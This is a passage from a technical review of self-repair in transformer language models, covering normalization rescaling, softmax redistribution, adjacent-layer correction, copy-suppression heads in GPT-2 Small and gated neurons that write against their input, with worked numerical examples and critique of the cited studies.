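If French were such a coordinate in the earlier example, the sublayer would read practically nothing but past tense, at 0.60 before the doubling and 0.35 after it. Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. If the outlier makes up a fraction r of the stream's length, and its scale is at most ε times the largest scale, then the size of the normalized output is at most

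√(1 − r² + ε²r²)

times the largest scale. With ε close to 0, raising r from 0.80 to 0.94 lowers the limit from 0.60 to 0.35. The outlier works as a volume control for everything else.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) states that a coordinate can grow very large without much altering what the next block computes. That is true if the whole stream grows in proportion, but a coordinate that grows alone also changes the stream's direction, which shrinks the other readings. In the table, going from 16 to 40 units barely changes the reading of French but cuts past tense from 0.18 to 0.07.

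To test whether models depend on these large values, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models with a cap on the values in the stream, which otherwise peak at about 6,000. At a cap of 1,000, the final loss rose from 1.964 to 1.970. At a cap of 100 or lower, training diverged. Much of the damage seems to come through attention, because when they added a learned gate to the attention sublayers, training finished even at a cap of 10, and the final loss rose by only 0.003.

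They also replaced RMSNorm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so that a strong coordinate could no longer weaken the others. The peak fell to 73 and the loss rose to 2.216, though this model trained only at a much lower learning rate, which may account for some of the difference. In another variant they kept RMSNorm and added a small learned gate after it. The peak fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951, as one would expect if the large values had served the same purpose as the gate. Several of these differences are only a few thousandths, so the diverged runs are better evidence. Those runs suggest that some overly strong components are useful, and that a network that damped them would perform worse.

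### How removing a head rescales the logits

The normalization before the unembedding matrix has the same effect on logits. Let r be the final stream, s the factor by which normalization divides it, and w the direction that the model reads for the correct token, with the learned scales folded in. The logit is ⟨r, w⟩/s. If an experimenter ablates a head with no attention or MLP layers after it, the stream changes by Δh and the factor becomes s′, so

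logit′ = ⟨r + Δh, w⟩ / s′ = (s/s′) · ⟨r, w⟩/s + (s/s′) · ⟨Δh, w⟩/s

The expression ⟨r, w⟩/s is the original logit, and ⟨Δh, w⟩/s is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives the formula of Rushing and Nanda:

Δlogit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · ΔDE

The first term rescales everything the model had already computed, and the second is the loss of the head.

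Suppose w gives French and past tense a weight of 1 each. With 4 units of French and 3 of past tense, the logit is 7/5 = 1.40. A head supplied 1 of the 4 units of French, so its direct effect is 1/5 = 0.20. Removing it leaves 3 units of each and a length of 4.24, so the logit becomes 6/4.24 = 1.41. The smaller length adds 0.25 and the lost unit of French subtracts 0.24, so the logit rises slightly even though the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda saw this in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive.

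A surplus gives the opposite result. Raising French from 4 to 8 adds 0.80 of direct effect, but the logit drops to 11/8.54 = 1.29. In this example the logit is highest at exactly 3 units of French, where the stream points in the same direction as w. A researcher who plotted the logit against the amount of French would see it fall on both sides of 3 and could easily mistake 3 for a set point, even though the stream keeps whatever amount it has.

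The first term counts as repair when the logit is positive and s is larger than s′, meaning that the ablation shortened the stream. We should expect ablation to shorten it. Write the stream as the head's output h plus the rest, q. Its squared length is ‖q‖² + 2⟨q, h⟩ + ‖h‖², and zero ablation leaves only ‖q‖², so the stream gets shorter unless h points against q strongly enough that 2⟨q, h⟩ is less than −‖h‖². Resample ablation replaces h with another vector. If that vector is about as long as h, the stream gets shorter only if the replacement has a smaller dot product with q than h did.

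This fits what Rushing and Nanda measured for one head of Pythia-160M, where the scale factor shrank most reliably under zero ablation and least reliably under resample ablation. They selected tokens where the head's direct effect was large. Other components were probably pushing towards the same word on those tokens, so the factor may well shrink less often on ordinary text.

The rescaling favours tokens that already had higher logits, regardless of what the removed head contributed. If two tokens' logits differ by 10, a ratio s/s′ of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2.

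Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final normalization accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair, but this figure is less reliable than it appears. They took the self-repair on each token, subtracted the changes in later heads and MLP layers, and assigned the remainder to normalization. They then divided that remainder by the head's direct effect rather than by the total repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and later parts of the model restore 0.6 of it, with 0.3 coming from normalization, then normalization accounts for 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the repair.

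They also limited each token's result to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging, so tokens on which rescaling made the loss worse count as 0. They note in their appendix that the figure could partly mean that rescaling exceeds the head's whole direct effect in 30 per cent of cases. This passive effect is probably common in the later layers of several models. The remaining repair has to come from heads and neurons that change their output. To separate the two effects, Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the normalization factor during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

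### Softmax moves attention elsewhere

Softmax raises e to the power of each attention score and divides the results by their sum, so the weights add up to 1. If a head can attend to two tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising one score by 1 lifts its weight to 0.73, raising it by 2 gives 0.88, and raising it by 5 gives 0.99. The head's output is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which carry the content it copies, so no score can make the output longer than the longest of them. But softmax doesn't limit the length of the value vectors, so if one doubles in length, the weights stay the same and that token's contribution to the output doubles.

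When a score falls, the lost weight moves to the other tokens in proportion to the weight they already have. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can hide a score's importance. In its example, three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If an experimenter removes either of the first two scores, the other token takes all the weight and the head still outputs 1. If both are removed, the weight moves to the third token and the output falls to 0. The researchers call this effect attention self-repair.

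It also misleads methods that estimate importance from gradients, which here measure how the output would respond to a tiny change. Let pⱼ be the weight of token j, aⱼ its score, and gⱼ the rate at which a logit z rises with pⱼ. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = pⱼ · Σₖ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the example, every term in the sum is zero because g is the same for the first two tokens and the third token has no weight. Measured by the gradient, neither score has any importance, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

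Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every model and input they tested. Their correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes only how gradients are calculated. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by a number above 1 to flatten the weights. If the weights in the example flatten to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first score becomes 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08. GIM also treats the normalization factor as a constant, so the gradients exclude the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found.

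GIM outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, but it is less clear that undoing self-repair is the reason. The researchers note that a higher temperature also changes gradients in other ways, and in Qwen-2.5 1.5B the temperature step sometimes made the explanations less accurate.

Redistributing weight to other tokens preserves a head's output only if their value vectors supply similar content. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head can't lower all of them. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that producing a small output can therefore require concentrating the weight. A head that puts 0.8 of its weight on a token with a value near zero writes only about a fifth of what it would write by attending to the other tokens alone. Training can favour a very high score on such a token because that score shrinks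 the head's whole output.

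## Layers that reverse part of the previous layer's output

In several widely used model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues discovered this effect and named it the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism (TLCM). It subtracts from the stream itself, whereas normalization only makes a contribution smaller relative to the rest of the stream. TLCM occurs while a model processes ordinary text, so researchers can observe it without removing or adding anything.

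### Opposition between neighbours

Patrawala and colleagues compared layers' contributions in models from seven families, run on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText dataset. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the contributions of neighbouring layers have an average cosine of about −0.2. Individual pairs typically fall between −0.3 and −0.15, and the lowest reach −0.4. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and appears in models of different sizes, including chat models. GPT-2 and Phi models lack it, perhaps because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off activations.

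The cosines for single tokens have two peaks, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. The cutoff for counting a correction, −0.1, is in the dip between them. At a given token, two neighbouring layers tend either to oppose each other clearly or to reinforce each other mildly. The larger peak is about six standard deviations below the average cosine for contributions taken from different tokens.

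A cosine of −0.2 between the contributions of consecutive layers is only a modest reversal. The square of the cosine gives the share of the later contribution's squared length that lies along the earlier one, which is 4 per cent at −0.2 and 16 per cent at −0.4. At either value, most of a layer's output does not correct the previous layer's output.

The outputs of layers two or more apart are on average perpendicular or point the same way. This would not happen if every layer only erased a fixed share of the residual stream. If one layer wrote 10 units and each later layer removed 20 per cent of what remained, the next layer would subtract 2 units and the one after that 1.6, so both should oppose the original layer to nearly the same degree. Either layers mainly erase the newest content, or later layers also write some of the older content back, which would hide the erasure in the average.

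### Training, tokens and context

The correction develops during pretraining, before the later stage that turns a model into a chatbot. Patrawala and colleagues examined three models from the developers of OLMo, using seven published copies of each, saved at different points in pretraining. OLMo 7B shows no consistent opposition at 5 per cent of training. At 21 per cent, after about half a trillion tokens, negative cosines appear between neighbouring layers in the middle of the network, then strengthen and spread to more layers. The test text for this comparison was only about 500 tokens of a programming tutorial, although the researchers report that longer texts hardly change the result.

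The amount of correction also depends on the token. Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 100 writing requests, which gave 79,000 tokens, and counted how many pairs of neighbouring layers fell below −0.1 at each token. They ran the same text through Gemma 2 2B.

| Token | Corrected pairs, Llama 3.1 8B | Corrected pairs, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Dollar sign | 12.6 | 15.1 |
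| "4" | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| "community" | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| "blog" | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Marker that opens the text | 0 | 1 |

Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers form 31 neighbouring pairs. About 40 per cent of these pairs show a correction at a line break and 27 per cent at "community", compared with about one pair in 600 expected by chance. In both models, numbers and punctuation have more corrections than words with a definite topic. The researchers suggest that correction accompanies the use of context. For example, "202" may begin a year or sit in the middle of a longer number, while "sustainability" means much the same anywhere, and the marker that opens the text has no context.

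The full lists fit this explanation less well. Llama's high-correction tokens include "take", "well" and "need", whose dependence on context is harder to judge. "Jul" and "Today" also rank near the top, but each occurs exactly 100 times in the 100 documents, with a standard error of zero. A fixed header at the start of every document would produce that result, and each token's 100 occurrences would then amount to a single measurement.

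Token position gives some further support, since later tokens have more context to draw on. Across 2,000 long WikiText documents, each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text is associated with about one more corrected pair per token, out of 31. This is a small effect for so much extra text, and position is only a rough measure of how much context a token needs.

Patrawala and colleagues also found that the outputs of attention sublayers in different layers mostly agree with each other. MLP outputs oppose both the attention output just before them and the next layer's MLP output. Attention outputs oppose earlier MLP outputs. The MLPs therefore do more of the correcting, but attention sublayers do some of it.

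### Scaling one layer and watching the next

Neighbouring layers could also produce these results by responding in opposite ways to the same cue in the text. To test whether the later layer reacts to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues changed the earlier layer's contribution and recorded the next layer's output. This is the most direct test of the damping hypothesis at the level of whole layers.

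Let a be a layer's contribution at one token and x the stream before that layer. The next layer normally reads x + a. In the experiment it reads

x + (1 + α)a

with α running from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At −1 the earlier contribution is missing, at 0 it is normal, and at 1 it has doubled. For each value, the researchers computed the cosine between the original a and the next layer's output.

The opposition grows almost linearly with α in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B where the correction is active. A layer that responded only to a shared cue would not show this growth. Normalization doesn't easily explain it either. If a larger residual stream norm only shrank the next layer's whole output, the cosine would stay the same, so the output must turn towards −a as the amount of a increases.

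However, the turn could happen in two ways, and only one of them is damping. Suppose a is 10 units long, and the next layer normally writes −2 units along a and 9.8 units of other content.

| Case | Written along a | Other content | Cosine | Feedback gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | −2 | 9.8 | −0.20 | – |
| a doubled, subtraction grows | −4 | 9.8 | −0.38 | −0.2 |
| a doubled, other content shrinks | −2 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0 |

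The paper reports cosines but not the lengths of the next layer's output, so its curves cannot distinguish the last two cases. The size of the feedback gain for doubled contributions is still unknown.

The results at the other end of the range, where the researchers removed the earlier contribution entirely, are more informative. The cosine became positive in some layers, most strongly in early ones. A cosine has the same sign as the amount written along a, whatever the output's length. In the example, that amount would have to rise from −2 to above 0 after the loss of 10 units, which means a gain below −0.2. So the output of those layers changes in the direction that offsets the disturbance.

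This also looks a little like a set point, because the next layer adds along a when a is absent and subtracts when a is present at its normal strength. Suppose it writes +1 when a is absent and −2 when 10 units are present. If the response is linear, it switches sign at 3.3 units, which could be a target. But a layer that always writes 1 unit along a and also erases 30 per cent of the a already present gives exactly the same numbers. The idea of a target would be more useful if the switch happened at the same amount of some recognizable content in many different texts. This experiment doesn't test that, because each curve uses the contribution at one token. Patrawala and colleagues add that the addition when a is absent may come from separate self-repair mechanisms, and that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

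The correction begins to weaken with larger additions. According to the paper's appendix, this happens when α is above 2, where the added amount is more than twice the original and the total is more than three times the original. The discussion section gives the threshold as "beyond 2×", which would be an earlier point if it refers to the total. Normalization makes some limit unavoidable, because the amount of a that the next layer receives levels off as a comes to dominate the stream. The near-linear response therefore applies to moderate changes. The published curves cover five randomly chosen tokens per layer, and a few of them don't follow the general trend at high α.

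### Some strong directions shrink and others grow

A layer's contribution contains many directions, and the next layer can affect them differently. Patrawala and colleagues took the symmetric part of the next layer's Jacobian, whose eigenvalues give the gain along its eigenvectors. For each of 50 cases with a correction and 50 without, they examined the 50 directions in which the previous layer's contribution was strongest.

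When there is a correction, the eigenvalues have a main peak near −1 and another near +0.5. For each extra unit from the earlier layer, the next layer subtracts about one unit along the directions in the main peak and adds about half a unit along those in the other. Without a correction, the eigenvalues have a single peak at 0, so the next layer barely responds to the strongest directions of the previous layer's contribution.

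This is poor evidence for a general rule that layers damp strong content. The researchers chose all 50 directions for their strength, yet some grow by half. The next layer must be distinguishing between directions by something other than strength.

The two peaks are not enough to determine the gain for the contribution as a whole, because the 50 directions hold only a little over 15 per cent of its variance and the rest could shift the average either way. Patrawala and colleagues have also changed their description of the result. They called the corrected subspace small in the abstract of their 2025 conference paper, but in the revised paper they describe the reinforced subspace as the smaller of the two.

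About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative. This suggests that the next layer would damp many vectors unrelated to the previous layer's output, although the average also depends on the size of the positive eigenvalues. In an independent study, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) also found evidence of such damping. They computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 WikiText samples. Their matrices include the stream that passes straight through, so an eigenvalue of size 1 means no change in length. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17 to 30 per cent of eigenvalues are larger than 1, and the rest shrink disturbances. These are roughly the layers where adjacent-layer correction is strongest.

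In untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues cluster near 1, so the shrinking, like the correction, is learned. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token at a time, so attention could not use any other token. This kind of shrinking therefore doesn't require a layer to compare the previous layer's contribution with the surrounding text, although each token's activations already contained context from earlier layers.

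The same study gives a reason for caution about the symmetric part of the Jacobian. About 98 per cent of the full Jacobian's eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which rotates a disturbance as well as stretching or shrinking it. Fernando and Guitchounts also measured how far each layer's most sensitive input directions overlap with the directions it writes in response. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. Once they removed the part that passes straight through, it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer of Llama. A layer that reduces a disturbance along its original direction may therefore also write a good deal in other directions.

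They found that the 64 output directions that one layer amplifies most overlap with the next layer's 64 most sensitive input directions no more than chance would predict. This does not rule out a close interaction between neighbouring layers, because the comparison leaves out the directions that matter for correction. A direction that a layer fully cancels has almost no effect on that layer's whole output, so it would not be among the 64 most sensitive ones.

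### The same layer's output from another token

Every disturbance in the scaling experiment is a multiple of the previous layer's actual contribution. The experiment doesn't test other vectors of the same length as a control, so it can't show whether the next layer would oppose them just as much.

In a closely related comparison, *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examines how the next MLP responds to the previous layer's contribution at the current token and to a contribution borrowed from the same layer at a different token. The borrowed vector is a fairer control than a random one because the layer does write it. In all ten models of the type the paper studies, the next MLP damps the current token's contribution *less* than the borrowed one.

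The next MLP reduces what the previous layer wrote, but it also shrinks other disturbances, and it shrinks a vector borrowed from another token more than the one that belongs at the current token. Patrawala and colleagues favour a "propose-and-reject" explanation, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. The stronger damping of the borrowed vector is compatible with some filtering by context, since that vector is out of place, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that the next MLP specifically targets the previous layer's output.

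The shrinking has a fairly mundane source. The ten models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of the stream. One reading, the gate, goes through a non-linear function, and the neuron multiplies the result by the other reading. A neuron whose gate is closed should contribute nothing, but the usual functions, SiLU and GELU, give slightly negative values for moderately negative inputs instead of exactly zero. SiLU, for example, is

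SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

which is about −0.27 at z = −1. *Closed Gates Leak* attributes the damping to neurons in this state.

Such a leak could produce a dose-response. Suppose a neuron's second reading measures the amount of "French" in the stream, and the neuron also writes along the direction for French. If its gate value is −0.27, it writes −2.7 when it reads 10 and −5.4 when it reads 20. The subtraction is proportional to the amount of French, and it requires neither detecting an excess nor storing a target. If the gate opens, the product becomes positive and the same neuron reinforces French. Many such neurons would give a nearly linear response, like the one in the scaling experiment, as long as their gate values stayed roughly constant.

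The result also means that damping can occur without a negative cosine. According to *Closed Gates Leak*, neighbouring layers cancel where the shrinking outweighs what the next layer would otherwise have written along the previous contribution. If a layer removes 2 units of the previous layer's contribution and independently writes 3 units of the same content, its output still agrees with the previous layer's despite the damping. This may be why layers further apart don't oppose each other on average, and it leaves open whether GPT-2 and Phi damp disturbances too.

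### Opposing the whole stream

A layer can also oppose the accumulated residual stream rather than the previous layer's output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measures the cosine similarity between each sublayer's output and the stream it is added to, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. The first layer's output is nearly perpendicular to the stream. The similarity is then mostly positive for a while, before becoming mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network. Near the middle it abruptly turns positive, and later sublayers reinforce what is already in the stream. The size of the layers' contributions relative to the stream drops at about the same point and rises again only in the last few layers.

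Other Llama and Qwen models show a similar pattern. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds the same sequence of positive, negative and positive phases in models of different sizes, with the switch at a similar fraction of the depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that updates are nearly perpendicular to the residual stream in the middle layers and increasingly aligned with it in later layers. The findings are more consistent on the reinforcement late in the network than on how much erasure comes before it.

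Layers strongly counteract the previous layer's output through the first two-thirds of the network, but they stop opposing the stream as a whole at about the halfway point. For a stretch after the middle, layers seem to oppose the previous layer's output while reinforcing the stream overall. Both can happen at once because the latest contribution is only a small part of the stream. We can therefore infer little about one kind of damping from the other.

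A layer can also erase content while its cosine stays near zero, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* acknowledges. A layer that removes 3 units from the stream and writes 30 units of new, perpendicular content has a cosine of only −0.1. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* finds that cosines in the Pythia models are lower on reasoning problems with more steps and takes this as a sign of more new computation, but more erasure could equally lower the cosine. Models also probably store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap, and writing one can look like strengthening or erasing another.

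Subtracting from the whole stream might matter less than it appears to, because it mainly changes the stream's length, which normalization removes before the next sublayer. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) tested this by splitting each sublayer's output into parts parallel and perpendicular to the stream, then scaling each part separately in all layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points for attention and by millions for MLPs, while removing the parallel part did far less harm.

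The parallel part has some use. He and colleagues found that removing it from the attention outputs lowered accuracy across a set of reasoning tasks, and that the model broke down quickly when they enlarged or reversed it in the MLP outputs. Their measure of the parallel part's size ignores its sign, so it doesn't distinguish opposition from reinforcement. Still, the model can keep working without most of what its sublayers subtract from the stream as a whole, which would be surprising if that subtraction were essential for damping.

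Removing the part of each layer's output that is parallel to the stream would leave most adjacent-layer correction in place. If the stream is 50 units long and a layer adds 10 units at right angles to it, the new length is about 51. A correction pointing straight back along those 10 units has a cosine of about −0.2 with the new stream, so 96 per cent of its squared length is perpendicular to the stream and would remain. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models depend on this correction.

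### Features that last for one layer

Reversal complicates interpreting models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common method. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by the texts on which it is active. An SAE trained on a single layer can show two features at the same strength even if the next layer cancels one and strengthens the other by 50%. Its output doesn't show that the canceled feature has little lasting effect along its own direction.

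Patrawala and colleagues suggest this reversal could explain why many features seem unrelated to the text. They cite a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, in which a language model judged more than half of the active features to be irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. The connection is plausible but untested. Poor feature labels would produce the same figure. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check whether the irrelevant features are the ones the next layer removes.

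Transcoders may handle these reversals better than SAEs. A transcoder learns to predict a sublayer's output from its input, rather than reconstructing activations at one point, so it can represent a correction as a function of that input. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can read the stream at one layer and write to several later ones, so it can represent both the original contribution and its partial reversal. Patrawala and colleagues cite research in which transcoders gave more interpretable features than SAEs, though that advantage could have other causes, since a transcoder solves a different task.

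The problem is probably limited, because an SAE trained on the residual stream sees the contributions of all earlier layers, and on average the next layer opposes only the most recent one. If the two layers' contributions have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, about 80 per cent of the earlier contribution remains along its original direction. Features are at risk if they lie along directions that the next layer cancels almost completely, and researchers can look for them by running that layer and measuring what is left.

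## Attention heads and neurons that subtract what earlier parts wrote

A measurement on a whole layer adds up the outputs of many attention heads and thousands of neurons, so it can't show which of them subtract or what triggers them. Researchers have analyzed a few individual heads and neurons that subtract what earlier parts of the model wrote. For each one, we can ask what it detects, what it subtracts, and whether it subtracts more when there is more to remove.

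### Heads that clear an earlier head's output

The simplest case is in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. Janiak and colleagues tracked the output of one of its attention heads, L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero), through the residual stream. The output stays close to full strength until the end of layer 1. Six of the eight attention heads in layer 2 then write in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 90.7 per cent of it. In the middle half of cases, they remove 70 to 113 per cent, so they sometimes overshoot and leave a little of the opposite sign.

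When Janiak and colleagues stopped these heads from copying L0H2's output, 91 per cent of that output remained in the residual stream, compared with 12 per cent in the normal run. The heads therefore respond to L0H2's output by removing about 79 per cent of it, which corresponds to a feedback gain of roughly −0.8.

With fixed attention weights, a head's output is proportional to the normalized input it copies. Doubling L0H2's output should therefore nearly double the erasure, until normalization flattens the response. So these heads probably erase more when L0H2 writes more, although Janiak and colleagues compared only L0H2's normal output with none.

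Even so, this looks like routine clearing of used content rather than control of an excess. On random samples of the model's training text, the heads remove nearly all of an ordinary amount of output, which a mechanism for controlling excess would leave alone. The timing also fits routine clearing, because the output lasts for two layers, where other components can read it, and then disappears. Elhage and colleagues suggested this kind of memory management. This experiment doesn't test whether later components reuse the freed direction.

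The erasure may also help by removing a bias towards certain tokens. L0H2's output happens to line up with the directions that raise the logits of "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore used in Python code, so if it reached the end of the network, it would favour those tokens whatever the text was about. When Janiak and colleagues gave the model the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", L0H2 appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But the apparent effect was just as large when they fed the head unrelated text, so the head can't have been using the prompt. On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent effect on the gap between the model's two most likely tokens.

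Because L0H2's contribution seems to vary little with the text, the layer-2 heads can cancel it at one token by copying from other tokens. If an experimenter added a surplus at a single token, the heads would probably erase less of it, unless they attend mainly to that token. L0H2 is also unlikely to be typical. Janiak and colleagues tracked the output of every head and MLP in the model and picked out L0H2 as the most interesting, and GELU-4L is far smaller than the models that people use.

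### Copy suppression

Head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, comes closer to damping an excess. It lowers the model's confidence in words that earlier components have copied from the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and". First, components in earlier layers predict that the next word is "love" again, since a word that has already appeared in a text is more likely to appear later. Second, L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love". Third, it writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

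The head's weights support this account. Each token has an unembedding direction, the direction in the final residual stream that raises its logit. McDougall and colleagues fed L10H7 each token's unembedding direction, as if the model were predicting only that token. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the head attended most to that same token. It did much worse when they fed it the vector that represents a token as input text, so it matches the model's predictions to the words in the text rather than simply matching similar vectors. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token put that token among the ten that the head suppresses most, out of about 50,000.

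To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they kept only what the head copies from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of each copy that lowers that token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, compared with how far they moved when the head's direct effect was replaced by its average. The stripped-down head preserved 76.9 per cent of the original effect, and 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where the head matters most.

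That figure depends on the measure. The stripped-down head reproduced 82 per cent of L10H7's average effect on the model's loss, but only 45 per cent when the researchers counted the size of the change on each token, whether it helped or hurt. The same filtering preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so the test is fairly lenient, which explains part of the 76.9 per cent. L10H7 still scored higher than any other head.

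### Does the suppression grow with the prediction?

McDougall and colleagues tested this directly, using sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and Mary gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "John". In GPT-2 Small, several heads known as name movers copy the correct name into the prediction. L10H7 and a later head, L11H10, then suppress it, though not by enough to change the answer. The researchers took the output of one name mover and added increasing multiples of it to the stream that the suppressing heads use to compute where to attend. The suppressing heads' attention scores on the correct name rose as the multiple increased.

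The score still rose when they added only the part of the vector along the name's unembedding direction. It also rose when they froze the normalization factor, so passive rescaling, which complicates many of these experiments, doesn't explain the result. This is about the cleanest dose-response shown for a single component, but the response is in attention scores, not in how much the head subtracts.

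The difference matters when the excess is large. Softmax turns the scores into weights that can't exceed 1, and the vector the head copies doesn't grow with the current prediction, because it comes from the earlier word. Suppose the head starts with a weight of 0.2 on "love", which is close to the average that McDougall and colleagues measured where the head matters most. Suppose also that the head would subtract 5 units at a weight of 1, and that every 2 extra units of "love" in the stream raise the attention score by 1.

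| Extra units of "love" | Attention on the earlier "love" | Units subtracted | Feedback gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.0 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 3.2 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 4.9 | −0.39 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 5.0 | −0.20 |

In this example, the head offsets about half of a moderate surplus but only a fifth of a large one. Someone who tested the head only with a very large vector would conclude that it hardly damps anything.

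The mechanism also works only on words that already appear in the text. If an earlier component pushed far too hard towards a word that had not yet occurred, L10H7 would have no earlier occurrence to attend to. The head doesn't correct predictions towards a target level either. When the prediction of "love" weakens, the head attends less to the earlier "love" and subtracts less, but it never adds "love". Subtracting less still makes up for part of the loss when an experimenter removes the copying heads.

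L10H7 doesn't distinguish wrong copied words from right ones, as the sentences about John and Mary show. On ordinary text, it helps on average, but it hurts the prediction on almost as many tokens as it helps. So the excess it reduces is excess relative to what copying alone would predict, and it sometimes removes confidence that the model should have kept.

### What the head actually reads

The simplest explanation is that L10H7 measures the residual stream along each word's unembedding direction, which indicates how strongly the model is predicting that word. McDougall and colleagues tested this by recalculating the head's attention from that measurement alone for each earlier word. Only 25 per cent of the head's effect remained.

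They then tested a looser version of the hypothesis. The head often suppresses related forms of a word along with the word itself, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons", so they let each word's measurement include the directions of those forms. They also fitted a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary. These changes raised the figure to 61 per cent. Most of the worst remaining failures involved capitalized words, which suggests that the head was still suppressing copies that the test did not detect.

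Something else in the residual stream evidently also affects where the head attends. When the researchers split up the name movers' output, the part perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding direction contributed slightly more to the head's attention than the part along it. They don't know what the perpendicular part represents. It could be a signal that some head is copying, which would appear alongside the prediction but wouldn't necessarily grow as the prediction gets stronger.

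In a steering experiment, adding a plain "love" vector to the stream supplies only part of what L10H7 normally reacts to, so L10H7 may respond more weakly than it would to an overactive copying head. A small gain for an artificial vector therefore doesn't show that the network fails to damp the component the vector imitates.

### Calibration, and weaker cases in other models

A model is well calibrated if the tokens it predicts with 80 per cent probability are correct 80 per cent of the time. Most of GPT-2 Small's heads make its predictions more concentrated and the model more overconfident. L10H7 does the opposite, more clearly than any other head. An appendix to the paper says that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This is presumably a mistake, since removing a head that lowers overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

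Calibration may be a side effect, because a head that suppressed indiscriminate copying for any reason would also lower the model's confidence on many tokens. McDougall and colleagues leave open why training produces such heads.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in several families of models, up to a Pythia model with about 6 billion parameters. An earlier version of their paper, *Copy Suppression* (2023), repeats the attention test on every head of GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that write most strongly against the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. The same heads also tend to account for "anti-induction", in which a sequence repeats and a head suppresses the token that followed it the first time. Writing against the correct name and anti-induction both looked specific to their tasks, but they seem to come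 from one general mechanism.

The effect is much weaker in Llama 2 7B and 13B. Both contain heads that suppress copies on general text, but each head has far less influence on the logits, perhaps because larger models spread the work over more heads. On the sentences about names, the Llama heads don't divide into those that favour the correct name and those that oppose it. L10H7 therefore clearly shows that a transformer can learn this kind of damping, but it is a poor guide to how strong the damping from a single head is in a larger model.

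### Neurons that write against their own input

A neuron can oppose what it reads much more directly than a head can, because its weights can let it read one direction in the residual stream and write the opposite direction back. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, looked for such neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen. They used only the weights, so they could classify every neuron without running the models on any text.

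All 12 models have gated MLPs. If y is the normalized stream, a neuron's contribution is

SiLU(⟨w_gate, y⟩) · ⟨w_in, y⟩ · w_out

where w_gate, w_in and w_out are the neuron's gate, input and output vectors. (The Gemma models use GELU, which has a similar shape.) Gerstner and Schütze counted two vectors as related if their cosine was beyond 0.5 in either direction, which gives six classes.

| Class | Output compared with input vector | Output compared with gate vector | Effect when the gate is open | Where it is common |
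|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Related | Adds to what it detects | Few neurons |
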